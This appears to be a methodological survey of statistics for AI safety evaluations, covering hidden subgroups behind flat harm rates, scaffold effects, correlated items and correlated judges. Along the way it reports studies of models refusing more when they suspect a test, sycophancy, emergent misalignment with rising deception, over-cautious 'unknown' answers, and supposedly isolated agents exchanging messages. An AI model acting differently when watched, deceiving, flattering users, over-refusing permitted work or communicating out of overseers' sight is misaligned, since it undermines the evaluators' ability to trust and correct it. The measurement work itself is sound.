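A *latent class model* needs neither labels nor features. It assumes that each item belongs to one of *G* unobserved classes, and that all items in a class have the same harm rate under a given condition. From B to C, there are three such classes: the phishing items, the self-harm items and the rest. The likelihood of the data is

$$L=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\pi_g\,P(x_i\mid g),$$

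where $\pi_g$ is the share of items in class *g* and $P(x_i\mid g)$ is the probability of item *i*'s harmful counts if it belongs to that class. This model assumes that responses are independent once the class is known, which is a form of local independence.

The usual way to fit the model is as follows:

1. Start with random class shares and harm rates.
2. For each item, compute the probability that it belongs to each class.
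3. Re-estimate the shares and rates, weighting each item by those probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising, then start again from other random values and keep the best result.

Adding classes never worsens the fit, so the analyst needs a penalty for complexity. The most common is the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which equals −2 ln *L* + *q* ln *N* for a model with *q* unknowns. The analyst fits models with one class, then two, and so on, and chooses the one with the lowest BIC, as *Sparse Latent Class Analysis For Dichotomous Responses* (2026) describes. Other criteria can select a different number of classes. In an example from *Advancing clustering methods in physics education research* (2025), BIC selected three classes while a stricter criterion selected two.

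Analysts often distrust very small classes. *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026) rejected a fifth class that contained 0.8% of the sample, partly because of its size and partly for other good reasons, including a higher BIC. In a safety evaluation, however, a tiny class may be what the evaluator is looking for. Suppose an evaluator samples 200 items ten times under each condition, and one item goes from no harmful responses to nine while the rest stay at a rate of 0.01. Giving that item its own class adds three parameters, which raises the BIC penalty by 16, but it lowers −2 ln *L* by about 60. A single-item class can therefore lower BIC if the difference is large enough.

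BIC can also favour classes that don't exist. Suppose the harm rates of 200 items follow a beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, which has a mean of 0.10, with most items near zero and a long tail of higher rates. There are no separate groups, yet with ten responses per item, BIC prefers two classes to one by about 95 points. This happens because a single class allows no variation between items, so the model needs extra classes to reproduce the tail. The fit puts roughly three quarters of the items at a harm rate of 0.04 and one quarter at 0.3, so an evaluator might report a dangerous quarter that is only the upper part of a smooth range. *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* points out that analysts use the same fit statistics whether they are looking for real groups or approximating an oddly shaped distribution.

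*Skew t Mixture Latent State-Trait Analysis* suggests allowing a more flexible shape within each class. For harm rates, the simplest way to do this is to also fit a beta-binomial model. In the example, its BIC would be about 10 points lower than the two-class model's, which is a reason to doubt the two classes.

### Descriptions in plain language

Classes and scanned subgroups still need someone to read the items and say what they have in common. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, have language models write the description and test it:

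1. Group the prompts by topic, and have both versions of the model respond to them.
2. Set aside some prompts in each group for testing.
3. Show a strong model about 20 responses from each version to the remaining prompts, and ask it to describe the difference.
4. Give a second model this description and one response to a held-out prompt. Without knowing which version wrote the response, it scores how well the response fits each version. Repeat this for many responses.
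5. Test whether the scores separate the two versions, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% to all the descriptions.

They applied this to three changes: training Llama 3.1 8B on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, editing ten facts in Llama 3 8B, and making Llama 2 7B forget Harry Potter. The prompts were statements about personality and values (from Persona), the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences (from BOLD), and questions that invite common misconceptions (from TruthfulQA). The table shows how many descriptions passed the test, averaged over three runs.

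| Change | Persona, of 135 | BOLD, of 50 | TruthfulQA, of 15 | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 | 73% |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 | 46% |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 | 5% |

The edited model had side effects that a fixed benchmark missed. Its yes-or-no answers to the Persona statements hardly changed, but its longer responses often drifted to Albania and the Soviet Union. This was probably because one edit had made Tirana the answer to an unrelated question. The model also seemed more likely to justify harm or deception.

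A description that passes the test helps to tell the two versions apart, but parts of it may still be false. In a check on another model, Pope and colleagues told one copy to adopt a persona, such as someone interested in acquiring power. Almost every group of prompts about other subjects produced a description that passed, but only 65% of the groups produced one that identified the persona. The others mostly produced descriptions of related but vaguer traits. A description that combines a change in style with a change in ethics could also pass because of the style alone. An evaluator who wants to report the ethical change should test it separately with a judge for that behaviour.

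The results also depend on the scoring model. For the edited facts, an average of 29 descriptions per collection passed with one scoring model, but only 14 and 17 with two others. The method can also miss rare failures because it is based on typical responses.

Skipping the held-out test would be much worse. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use language models to search for behaviour patterns. Without statistical control, 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. They then used half the queries to find patterns and half to test them, and limited the expected share of false discoveries to 10%. The limit held, but with the same number of queries this approach found 36% fewer true patterns on average.

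Some discoveries are lost because the method has to allow for overlap between patterns. "Helps with phishing" and "helps with fraud" may be true or false together, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure doesn't guarantee its limit under every kind of dependence. Madras and colleagues therefore use *e-values*, which behave like the wealth in Richter and colleagues' betting test and average at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. To report *k* out of *K* patterns with a limit of α, each reported pattern needs an e-value of at least *K*/(α*k*). For 5 patterns out of 20 and a limit of 10%, that is 40, which under one common conversion corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00016. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would accept 0.025. The version they use is somewhat less strict. Their method, DISCO, recovers some of the lost discoveries by basing *K* on the number of patterns it tests instead of a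 maximum fixed in advance. A safety team that can retest every candidate may do better with a looser limit in the first round, because a false alarm only means some extra queries, while a missed pattern may reach users.

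## Have safety-relevant subgroups been found while the mean harm rate stayed flat?

There are a few published cases, but the subgroups in them are mostly models or whole benchmarks, not items within one set of harmful requests. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, provides the most detailed evidence. Gringras ran six language models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three scaffolds, which produced 62,808 records, 60,112 of them usable. The scaffolds work as follows:

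- *ReAct*: the model reasons in steps and can call simple tools, such as a calculator, before it answers.
- *Multi-agent*: a second copy of the model criticizes the first copy's answer, which the first copy may then revise once.
- *Map-reduce*: the model splits the task into sub-questions, separate calls answer one sub-question each without seeing the rest, and a final call combines their answers with the original question.

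### One scaffold, five models

One of the benchmarks measures *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It has 500 opinion questions in which the user reveals their views and the model chooses from a list of answers. The table shows how often each model resisted the user's view, so a higher number is safer.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
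| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The average barely moved, although Opus became much more sycophantic and Llama much less. The gap between the most and least resistant models also shrank from 38 points to 16, so comparing the spread would have hinted at a change even if the scores weren't labelled by model.

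Gringras found the split with an ordinary breakdown by model and an interaction test. The models were known in advance, and the registered plan included a test of whether scaffolds affect models differently. Gringras chose this benchmark and scaffold afterwards as the clearest example, but that choice can't explain the result, because the changes for Opus and Llama are each more than five times their standard error. It is less certain that the average stayed flat, because Gringras had set an equivalence margin of two points and only ReAct passed the equivalence test on this benchmark.

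A developer who uses Opus would compare Opus with itself and see the drop immediately. The flat average across five models misleads people with a more general question, such as a company that approves a scaffold before choosing a model.

The drop may be partly a measurement problem. Under map-reduce, the scoring program couldn't extract an answer from 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice responses, compared with 0.3% without a scaffold, and it counted those responses as failures. Leaving them out reduces Opus's loss across the three multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7. Llama's gain is also ambiguous, because a model that chose answers at random would avoid the user's view at least half the time, so a scaffold that merely confused Llama would have raised its score from 11%. Confusion can't explain why Opus's score fell further below 50%.

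The answer format also matters. In a smaller experiment with 70 sycophancy items, Opus resisted the user's view 42.1% of the time when it chose from a list and 75.0% when it answered in its own words. A judge model scored the free answers, so the scoring method changed along with the format.

Individual items also moved in both directions. Of 2,473 model-item pairs, 336 flipped away from sycophancy under map-reduce and 330 towards it. The changes in the five models' averages account for about 220 of these 666 flips, and the rest cancelled out within individual models. The flips could come from hidden subgroups of items, but with only one response per item in each condition, they could also be noise. A control test of factual questions about AI points towards noise, or at least a disturbance unrelated to safety. Under map-reduce, 30.9% of its items flipped, compared with 26.9% of the sycophancy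 items, and its average changed by only 0.8 points.

### One model, several benchmarks

Cancellation within a single model is more worrying, because the model's developer could miss it. Gringras's results contain at least two examples, and a third appears in the average of all six models. Changes are in percentage points, and higher is again safer.

| Comparison | Average of all benchmarks | Improved | Got worse |
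|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, multi-agent | +0.6 | TruthfulQA: +9.7 | BBQ: −9.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, map-reduce | +0.9 | Sycophancy: +18.8 | Refusal of harmful requests: −11.2 |
| All six models, multi-agent | −0.8 | TruthfulQA: +4.1 | BBQ, answer stated in the passage: −16.9 |

The benchmarks' designers defined all the subgroups in this table before the experiment, so simple breakdowns were enough to find them. The average in the last row is also flat in the strict sense, because it passed the equivalence test.

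BBQ tests for social bias using short passages about people. In half the items, the passage doesn't contain the answer, so the correct reply is "unknown", and a guess may reveal a stereotype. In the other half, the passage states the answer. With a critic in the scaffold, the six models' combined score rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the first half but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the second. The models probably became too cautious rather than more prejudiced. When Gringras instructed them in a separate experiment to review answers strictly for bias, they replied "unknown" to 31.6% of the questions whose passage stated the answer, up from 9.4%. That makes a system less useful, but it isn't the kind of hidden danger that most concerns safety evaluators.

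Llama's result is closer to that danger. It refused 118 of 125 harmful requests when prompted directly but only 104 under map-reduce, while its average over all benchmarks rose slightly. This result also calls for caution because Gringras mentions Llama as an example, and an example picked from several models tends to overstate the effect. In addition, a language model judged the refusals, and when a second one rescored 50 responses from this benchmark, the two agreed only moderately.

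This benchmark's scoring makes such cancellation likely. It contains 375 harmless requests that a model should answer and 125 harmful ones that it should refuse, and the score is the share handled correctly. Greater compliance therefore raises the score on three quarters of the items and lowers it on the rest. Under map-reduce, for instance, GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless requests fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, which is about 75 more correct responses. Its compliance with harmful requests could have risen by almost 60 percentage points without lowering the combined score.

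Each of the six models ran in three scaffolds. In eight of the 18 combinations, the model's average over all benchmarks stayed within two points of the direct result. In at least three of those eight, the score on at least one benchmark changed by more than six points: the two in the table and DeepSeek under ReAct, which improved by 6.8 points on sycophancy. By contrast, the figures for GPT-5.2 under ReAct imply that no benchmark moved by more than about four points. Three out of eight is a high share, but it should not be expected elsewhere because it comes from one researcher's scaffolds and from an average that combines four different ideas of safety.

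### Splitting runs by what the model says

Some researchers group runs by what the model writes. A common criterion is *evaluation awareness*, which means that the model mentions in its reasoning that it may be being tested. If the model refuses more often in those runs, its suspicion may have caused the refusals. But because the remark occurs during the run, something earlier may have caused both the remark and the refusal.

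Suppose half of the prompts are blatantly harmful and half are subtly harmful. The model refuses the blatant ones 90% of the time and the subtle ones 30% of the time, whether or not it suspects a test. It mentions being tested in 80% of runs on blatant prompts and 20% of runs on subtle ones. A second condition, such as a new system prompt, halves the number of mentions and changes nothing else.

| Condition | Runs that mention a test | Refusals, test mentioned | Refusals, test not mentioned | All refusals |
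|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 78% | 42% | 60% |
| Second | 25% | 78% | 54% | 60% |

Mentioning a test has no effect on refusals, but under the first condition it appears to raise them by 36 points. No prompt's refusal rate changed under the second condition, but the model appears 12 points safer in runs that don't mention a test, because blatant prompts moved into that group. A split like this can therefore produce a subgroup shift under a flat mean even when the model's refusal rate on every prompt is unchanged.

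Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied a real version of this split in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*. They ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of the 55 harmful prompts that most often made it suspect a test. They separated runs where the model suspected the user was testing its abilities, such as following complicated instructions, from runs where it suspected the user was testing what it was willing to do. The model refused in 34.7% of the runs without any suspicion, 42.6% of those where it suspected a test of ability and 79.8% of those where it suspected a test of willingness.

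Comparing runs of the same prompt controls for how blatant or subtle the prompt is. Averaged over prompts, the model complied in 57.3% of runs with the first kind of suspicion and 25.2% of runs with the second, so the difference isn't only due to the prompts. But two runs of one prompt can diverge before the model mentions a test. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut the reasoning just before the remark and let the model continue, it made a remark of the same kind in 66% of the continuations, usually in the next sentence, so the earlier reasoning had apparently already made that kind of remark likely.

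To test for cause, they inserted the remark into the model's reasoning. For each of 52 prompts, they took a run in which the model expressed no suspicion, replaced one sentence of the reasoning and sampled 50 continuations. The model refused in 48.8% of continuations after a sentence about testing its ability to follow complex instructions, 58.7% after a neutral "testing me", and 70.7% after a sentence about testing its ability to refuse. Since the prompt and the preceding reasoning were the same each time, the sentence must have caused the 21.9-point difference between the first and the last. (The paper's text and one caption reverse the direction in places, but its table of refusal rates is clear.) Ten of the 11 specific sentences they tried shifted refusals in the expected direction.

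That causal effect is also an average, and without the 21 prompts that contributed most, it shrinks from 21.9 points to 4.6. Removing the largest values always lowers an average, but a drop this steep suggests that the sentence matters a lot for some prompts and little for most of the others.

None of this shows a subgroup shift under a flat mean. Zhuang and Aranguri did compare conditions by *steering* the model, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations to make it more or less suspicious that it was being tested. Steering towards suspicion reduced the second kind from 43.9% to 19.4% of all suspicious runs and raised the first kind from 28.9% to 57.0%. They don't report the overall refusal rate under steering, so we can't tell whether it stayed the same.

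Gringras's explanation for the sycophancy results has the same weakness. Map-reduce sometimes copied the user's political leaning, values or opinions into the sub-questions. The models resisted the user's view in 25.4% of those cases and in 39.7% of the others. The reported changes imply that, without a scaffold, the rates for the same two groups were about 31.6% and 35.4%. Roughly four points of the 14-point gap therefore existed before anything was copied, so they can't be evidence that the copied details caused the sycophancy. Gringras points out that this split doesn't identify a cause. A proper test would remove the personal details from the sub-questions and run the scaffold again.

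### Different servers behind one model name

Users of a hosted model can also unknowingly form subgroups if their requests reach different versions or settings. Gringras encountered this by accident when Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the 2,000 requests meant for Gemini 3 Pro, so the sycophancy results cover five models instead of six.

The remaining Gemini requests went through three services, one of which cut off long answers. The scoring program failed to extract an answer from 3.0% of that service's multiple-choice responses, compared with 0.6% for each of the other two. Across the multiple-choice benchmarks, ReAct seemed to lower Gemini's safety score by 1.6 points if failed extractions counted as unsafe, but to raise it by 0.6 points if they were left out. Part of the scaffold's apparent effect may therefore have come from the service that handled the requests.

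*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examined the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. None of the 13 documented a complete link between the model they had evaluated and the one they served. Such a link would require a version number for the evaluated model, another that customers can see in the API, and a clear rule for when a change in behaviour triggers a new evaluation. Four small probes in the audit found that responses could vary between hosts of DeepSeek V3, between languages within one deployment, and over 30 days. Because the documentation is incomplete, the audit can't identify the cause of these differences. It shows that hidden subgroups of traffic are possible, but it doesn't show that harm rose for some users and fell for others.

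The misrouted requests at Anthropic in 2025, which Chauvin and colleagues cite, are a larger example, but they concerned response quality, not harm. Faults like these are also more likely to be hidden by dilution than by cancellation. If 1% of requests reach a faulty server with a harm rate of 20% instead of 10%, the average rises only from 10.0% to 10.1%, even though no other responses improve. Detecting that rise reliably takes more than a million responses per condition. Breaking the results down by server would reveal the fault with a few hundred responses from each, but usually only the provider can do that.

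### When all behaviours move together

Changes to a model don't always improve some behaviours and worsen others. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. They trained each of eight open-weight models on each of 13 such datasets, producing 104 new versions. They then compared each version with its original on eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content, using about 400 items per behaviour and excluding any on the subject of the training data.

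They measured each change relative to the room left for deterioration. If *r* is the original rate of bad behaviour and *r*′ the new one, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now behaves badly every time. Averaged over the datasets, there are 64 such shifts, one for each model and behaviour. Only one is negative, at −0.001. Most models got worse at nearly everything, and the mean rose accordingly, so an evaluator who watched only the mean would have noticed.

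One model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed, either on average or in any of the eight behaviours measured. Its misalignment rate went from 13.5% to 13.7%, and no behaviour shifted by more than 0.005. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method may have affected this model less than the others because, in 48 of its 64 layers, the method didn't change the part that combines information from different tokens. If so, the result is only weak evidence about what happens when training does take effect. The shifts are also averages over 13 datasets, so opposite changes in individual versions of the model could have cancelled out.

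A mild case of cancellation appeared incidentally in the control models, which were trained on the same prompts with good answers. Four of the behaviours were scored against a reference answer, and those scores shifted by an average of only −0.023. Deception fell by 0.114 while the other three hardly moved, so the nearly flat average hid an improvement of roughly five percentage points.

Domingues and colleagues also compared the 104 versions with each other, and the results seem to support the existence of hidden subgroups. Many earlier studies measure emergent misalignment with a single rate based on eight questions. Among 1,317 pairs of versions with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Taking the largest of eight differences inflates the result somewhat, but the median largest difference was 0.28, compared with only 0.07 when a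 version was compared with itself on different samples of items. The behaviours were fixed in advance, and finding the differences required no distribution-level test.

However, the 68% describes pairs of separately trained models, not one model before and after a change. The identical rates and the eight behaviours were also measured on different questions, so the result doesn't show a single average splitting into opposing parts. A rate of zero on eight questions may only mean that the questions were too few or too narrow. The scale also exaggerates some differences. Deception accounts for 63% of the largest disagreements. The original models were already deceptive on 40% to 70% of the items, which left so little room for an increase that a shift of 0.20 corresponds to only 6 to 12 percentage points.

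### How often does a flat mean mislead?

Nobody can yet say reliably how often safety-relevant subgroups change while the mean harm rate stays flat. Studies that publish only averages don't show these changes, and researchers who find two large opposite changes are more likely to write about them than researchers who find nothing.

The contrast between Gringras's results and those of Domingues and colleagues suggests that a flat average is more likely to hide changes when the score combines conflicting measures. In Gringras's combined scores, the model succeeds on some items by refusing and on others by answering, or success on one benchmark conflicts with success on another, so a single change in the model's behaviour can move the parts in opposite directions. Domingues and colleagues count only bad behaviour, and the parts mostly rose together. An evaluator who reports one number for "safety"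 should therefore be much more suspicious of a flat result than one who reports only the harm rate on harmful requests.

For harmful requests alone, the evidence is thin. The closest case is Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B. Its flips cancelled out, but they could have been noise because there was only one reply per prompt. Gringras, Zhuang and Aranguri, and Domingues and colleagues all broke results down by known or observed categories rather than testing the whole distribution. Richter and colleagues did test the whole distribution of toxicity scores, but mean toxicity changed too. Repeating Xu and Wu's study of model updates with harmful requests instead of exam questions would show whether a flat harm rate hides the kind of exchange seen between conditions B and C.

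## Where does the independence of evaluation items fail?

Most calculations so far have treated the items as independent draws from a large pool, so that 200 items count as 200 separate pieces of evidence. Items in real test sets are often not independent, for example because an author filled in one template ten times. A group of items or responses that tend to have the same result is a *cluster*, and it carries less information than the same number of independent items or responses.

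Survey statisticians express the loss as a *design effect*. If each cluster has *m* observations (here *m* is a size, not the mean harm rate) and any two observations in a cluster have correlation *r*, the variance of the mean exceeds its value under independence by the factor

$$1+(m-1)r .$$

The *effective sample size* is the number of observations divided by this factor. It equals the number of independent observations that would estimate the mean as precisely. The same factor appeared earlier in the variance of an item's harmful count, where the cluster was the set of responses to one item.

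### Items built from one template

Suppose the 200 items come from 20 templates with ten variants each, such as one phishing request aimed at ten different banks. If the correlation within a template is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 200 items provide as much information as about 36 independent ones. At a mean harm rate of 0.10 and one response per item, the standard error rises from 2.1 to 5.0 percentage points. Writing more variants hardly helps, because 20 templates at this correlation can never provide more information than 20/0.5 = 40 independent items.

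| Templates × variants | Items | Independent items they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 10 | 200 | 36 |
| 20 × 100 | 2,000 | 40 |
| 40 × 5 | 200 | 67 |
| 100 × 2 | 200 | 133 |

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the true value can differ between conditions. Suppose the phishing items in the running example come from two of the 20 templates. Under A, where every item has a harm rate of 0.10, the correlation within templates is zero. Under B, items from the same template tend to fail or pass together, so the correlation is 0.81 and the 200 items give about as much information as 24 independent ones. The hidden subgroup creates this dependence, so a correlation measured on the old version of a model may not hold for the new one.

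An evaluator can estimate *r* by counting pairs of items from the same template that both produced a harmful response. The expected share of such pairs is $\bar{p}^2 + r\,\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$. Twenty templates with ten items each give 900 same-template pairs. If $\bar{p} = 0.1$, both responses would be harmful in about 9 of these pairs when *r* is 0, and in about 50 when *r* is 0.5.

Items can share an origin without sharing a visible template. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of cultural values with 225 scenarios. Experts approved 91 of them, and a language model wrote the rest using those 91 as seeds. Didenko and colleagues count the scenarios as separate units, but scenarios written from the same seed may amount to fewer independent items than their count. Two of the 225 are identical.

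All of this applies to conclusions about new templates. For conclusions about these 200 items alone, neither the templates nor the differences between items add uncertainty. Didenko and colleagues cite econometric work that makes a similar point, that correlation alone doesn't determine whether clustering matters, because this depends on how the units were sampled.

### Several responses to one item

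Pooling repeated responses as separate observations is an easier mistake to spot, and it can greatly understate the standard error. Didenko and colleagues gave each scenario to 20 models 30 or 50 times at temperature zero, asking them to choose between two acceptable actions. The correlation between two answers to the same scenario ranged from 0.748 to 1.000 across models. Each model gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers, which were equivalent to only 214 to 296 independent ones. Treating 6,750 such answers as independent would make the standard error about 5.5 times too small.

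Temperature zero is an extreme case, but a sharp subgroup has a similar effect at any temperature. Ten responses to each of the 200 items are equivalent to 2,000 independent responses under A but only about 241 under B.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open-weight models 529 Fermi questions, which call for rough estimates of quantities, and collected about 350 answers per model and question. Across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model to the same question had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. Averaging 30 independent answers without a systematic error on each question would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

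Subtracting the model's average error on each question in each run left almost no correlation between answers (−0.010 to 0.032). The answers were independent given the item, but they shared the model's average error on it. Repeated responses to an item are therefore good evidence about its harm rate, and an analyst may still shuffle them between conditions, but they can't replace new items.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

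When an evaluator distrusts a single verdict, asking the same judge again or adding other judges helps much less than one would expect from the number of verdicts.

In the 2026 version of *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez had seven open-weight models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model rated every item ten times under each of three prompts. On 150 items split almost evenly between right and wrong answers, the correlation *r* between two ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. With more ratings, that number approaches 1/*r*, which was at most two. Larger models didn't have clearly lower correlations. Under the standard prompt, the correlation was 0.885 for a model with 1 billion parameters and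 0.878 for one with 26 billion.

These correlations violate the independence assumption of latent class models. Zhang and Martinez used such a model to estimate judges' error rates without human labels. In all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset, its 95% interval for the rate of wrongly accepted answers excluded the value computed from human labels. The model estimates accuracy from consistency, so it overrates a judge that repeats the same mistake ten times. A beta-binomial version that allows for correlation had intervals that contained the human-label value in about 90% of cases on the balanced items, but they were about twelve times as wide.

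In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families on four tasks, each with 1,000 items, and correlated the judges' errors across items. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another in MNLI and SNLI, which of two explanations is more plausible in AlphaNLI, and which of two responses is better in RewardBench. All the tasks except RewardBench came with 100 human labels per item.

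| Task | Mean correlation of errors | Independent judges the nine are worth | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Ambiguous items explain only part of this, because the nine judges were equivalent to just 2.67 independent judges even on items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed. Human judgements also overlap, but less. Kohli estimates that ten annotators would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

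The limit of about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391) applies only to panels whose errors are as correlated as those measured here on MNLI, so Kohli's conclusion that no panel of current models can exceed it is too strong. The last column of the table also makes relying on a single judge look better than it is, because an evaluator needs the correct labels to know which judge is best.

Neither study used harm verdicts, so the figures may not carry over to safety evaluations. But a shared error would be especially harmful there. If all nine judges misclassified phishing emails as ordinary marketing, they would all label items 1 to 20 safe under B, and the measured mean harm rate would be about 1% instead of 10%. Adding judges that make the same error would increase the evaluator's confidence without correcting the figure.

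### Models from one family

Some analyses treat models as subjects, as an exam board treats students, and can count the same model several times. In the multilingual study by Zhang, Patel and colleagues, for instance, most of the configurations that were least safe in English came from just five models.

Other duplicates go unnoticed because they have different names. In the cultural-values test, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT made identical choices on all 214 scenarios with usable answers, so the 20 models were effectively 19. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found two entries in a hosting service's catalogue that disagreed with each other on 8.0% to 9.4% of items. Each entry disagreed with its own earlier responses slightly more often, on 10.0% to 10.2%, so both names probably referred to the same model.

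Apart from such duplicates, belonging to the same family seems to matter surprisingly little. On MNLI, the error correlation between judges from the same family was only about 0.05 higher than between judges from different families. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603, came from different families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's worth fell from 2.18 to 1.93.

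Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that answers from models of the same family were not clearly more correlated than answers from other models. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers provide about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Similar training text or the questions themselves could explain this correlation. Mistakes in the answer key probably aren't the main cause, because a check flagged only 5.5% of the items. Choosing one model per family removes near-copies but leaves most of the dependence.

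### Runs that share an environment

Separate runs of an evaluation can influence each other if they share files, servers or a communication channel. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents in one evaluation had exchanged messages. If one agent's idea spreads to hundreds of others, the number of agents that act on it is weak evidence of how often an isolated agent would.

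The Fermi experiments measured the effect of communication under controlled conditions. After giving their first answers, agents in a team saw one another's estimates and revised their own twice. The spread of estimates within teams fell by 93%, but the error shared by the answers to each question barely changed. Agreement between agents that have communicated is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

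A shared setting can make answers dependent even without communication. Some of the Fermi runs used an older prompt and others a revised one, so all answers in a run shared the effect of its prompt. For Qwen3-8B, this produced a correlation of up to 0.65 between teammates' errors, even after Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the model's average error on each question. In a safety evaluation, a software fault or a changed tool could similarly affect every item in one run. An evaluator who runs each condition only once would then mistake that effect for a difference between conditions.

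### Local independence and Yen's Q3

Researchers who compare many models often use *item response theory*, which comes from educational testing. A common version gives each model *v* an overall level $\theta_v$, and each item *i* a difficulty $b_i$ and a discrimination $a_i$, which sets how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a correct or safe response is

$$P_{vi}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_v-b_i)}} .$$

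The statistical model assumes *local independence*, meaning that once an evaluated model's overall level is known, its result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another. Two items may still be correlated across all models, because strong models tend to pass both. The assumption fails if the items remain correlated among models at the same overall level.

Wendy Yen's *Q3* statistic checks this. For each item, the analyst subtracts the predicted probability from each model's actual result, which is 1 or 0, and then correlates these residuals between items:

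$$Q_{3,ij}=\operatorname{corr}_v\!\left(x_{vi}-\hat{P}_{vi},\;x_{vj}-\hat{P}_{vj}\right).$$

A positive value means that models which do better than expected on item *i* also tend to do better than expected on item *j*. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography* quotes Yen as giving an expected value of about −1/(*n* − 1) for *n* locally independent items. No single cut-off suits every test, but analysts often flag pairs more than 0.2 above the average, according to *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions*.

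An average near zero can hide strongly dependent pairs of items. *Development and Psychometric Assessment of a Measurement Instrument for Functioning* reports an average Q3 of −0.016 for a 55-item questionnaire for women with breast cancer, close to the value expected under independence. But one pair of questions, about numbness at rest and numbness during activity, had a Q3 0.703 above that average.

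*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied the check to five benchmarks scored for accuracy, using thousands of models for each. The average Q3 was between 0.002 and 0.011, and between 0.2% and 2.1% of item pairs had a Q3 more than 0.20 above the average. Li and colleagues conclude that local independence holds reasonably well and that the remaining dependence probably comes from shared templates or topics.

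That conclusion is right for a typical pair of items, but small average correlations can add up over a long test. In the example with 20 templates, only 900 of the 19,900 pairs of items share a template. If those pairs have a correlation of 0.5 and all others have none, the average correlation is just 0.023, yet the design effect is 5.5. An average of 0.011 across 200 items would give a design effect of about 3.2. The comparison is rough because Q3 removes each model's overall level first, but it shows why an average near zero isn't enough to treat the items as independent.

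### Does the finding carry over to safety items?

Dependence may well be more common in safety tests. Of the five benchmarks, TruthfulQA had the largest share of dependent pairs, and it is the only one that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also included among their eight safety benchmarks. Li and colleagues also dropped items that more than 95% of models answered correctly. A safety evaluator can't leave out such items, because a dangerous new failure may appear on items that nearly every model used to answer safely.

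Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from 192 models on the eight safety benchmarks, estimated each model's level separately on each benchmark, and looked for common factors among the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance in these levels, so a single score can leave more than half of it unexplained. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

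The plain average of the benchmarks is a particularly poor summary. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models' levels on the first two correlated at 0.89, but both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard. A model that refuses too much can therefore have the same average as one that refuses too little. Even when the average is known, such a model's HarmBench result helps predict its results on the other two benchmarks.

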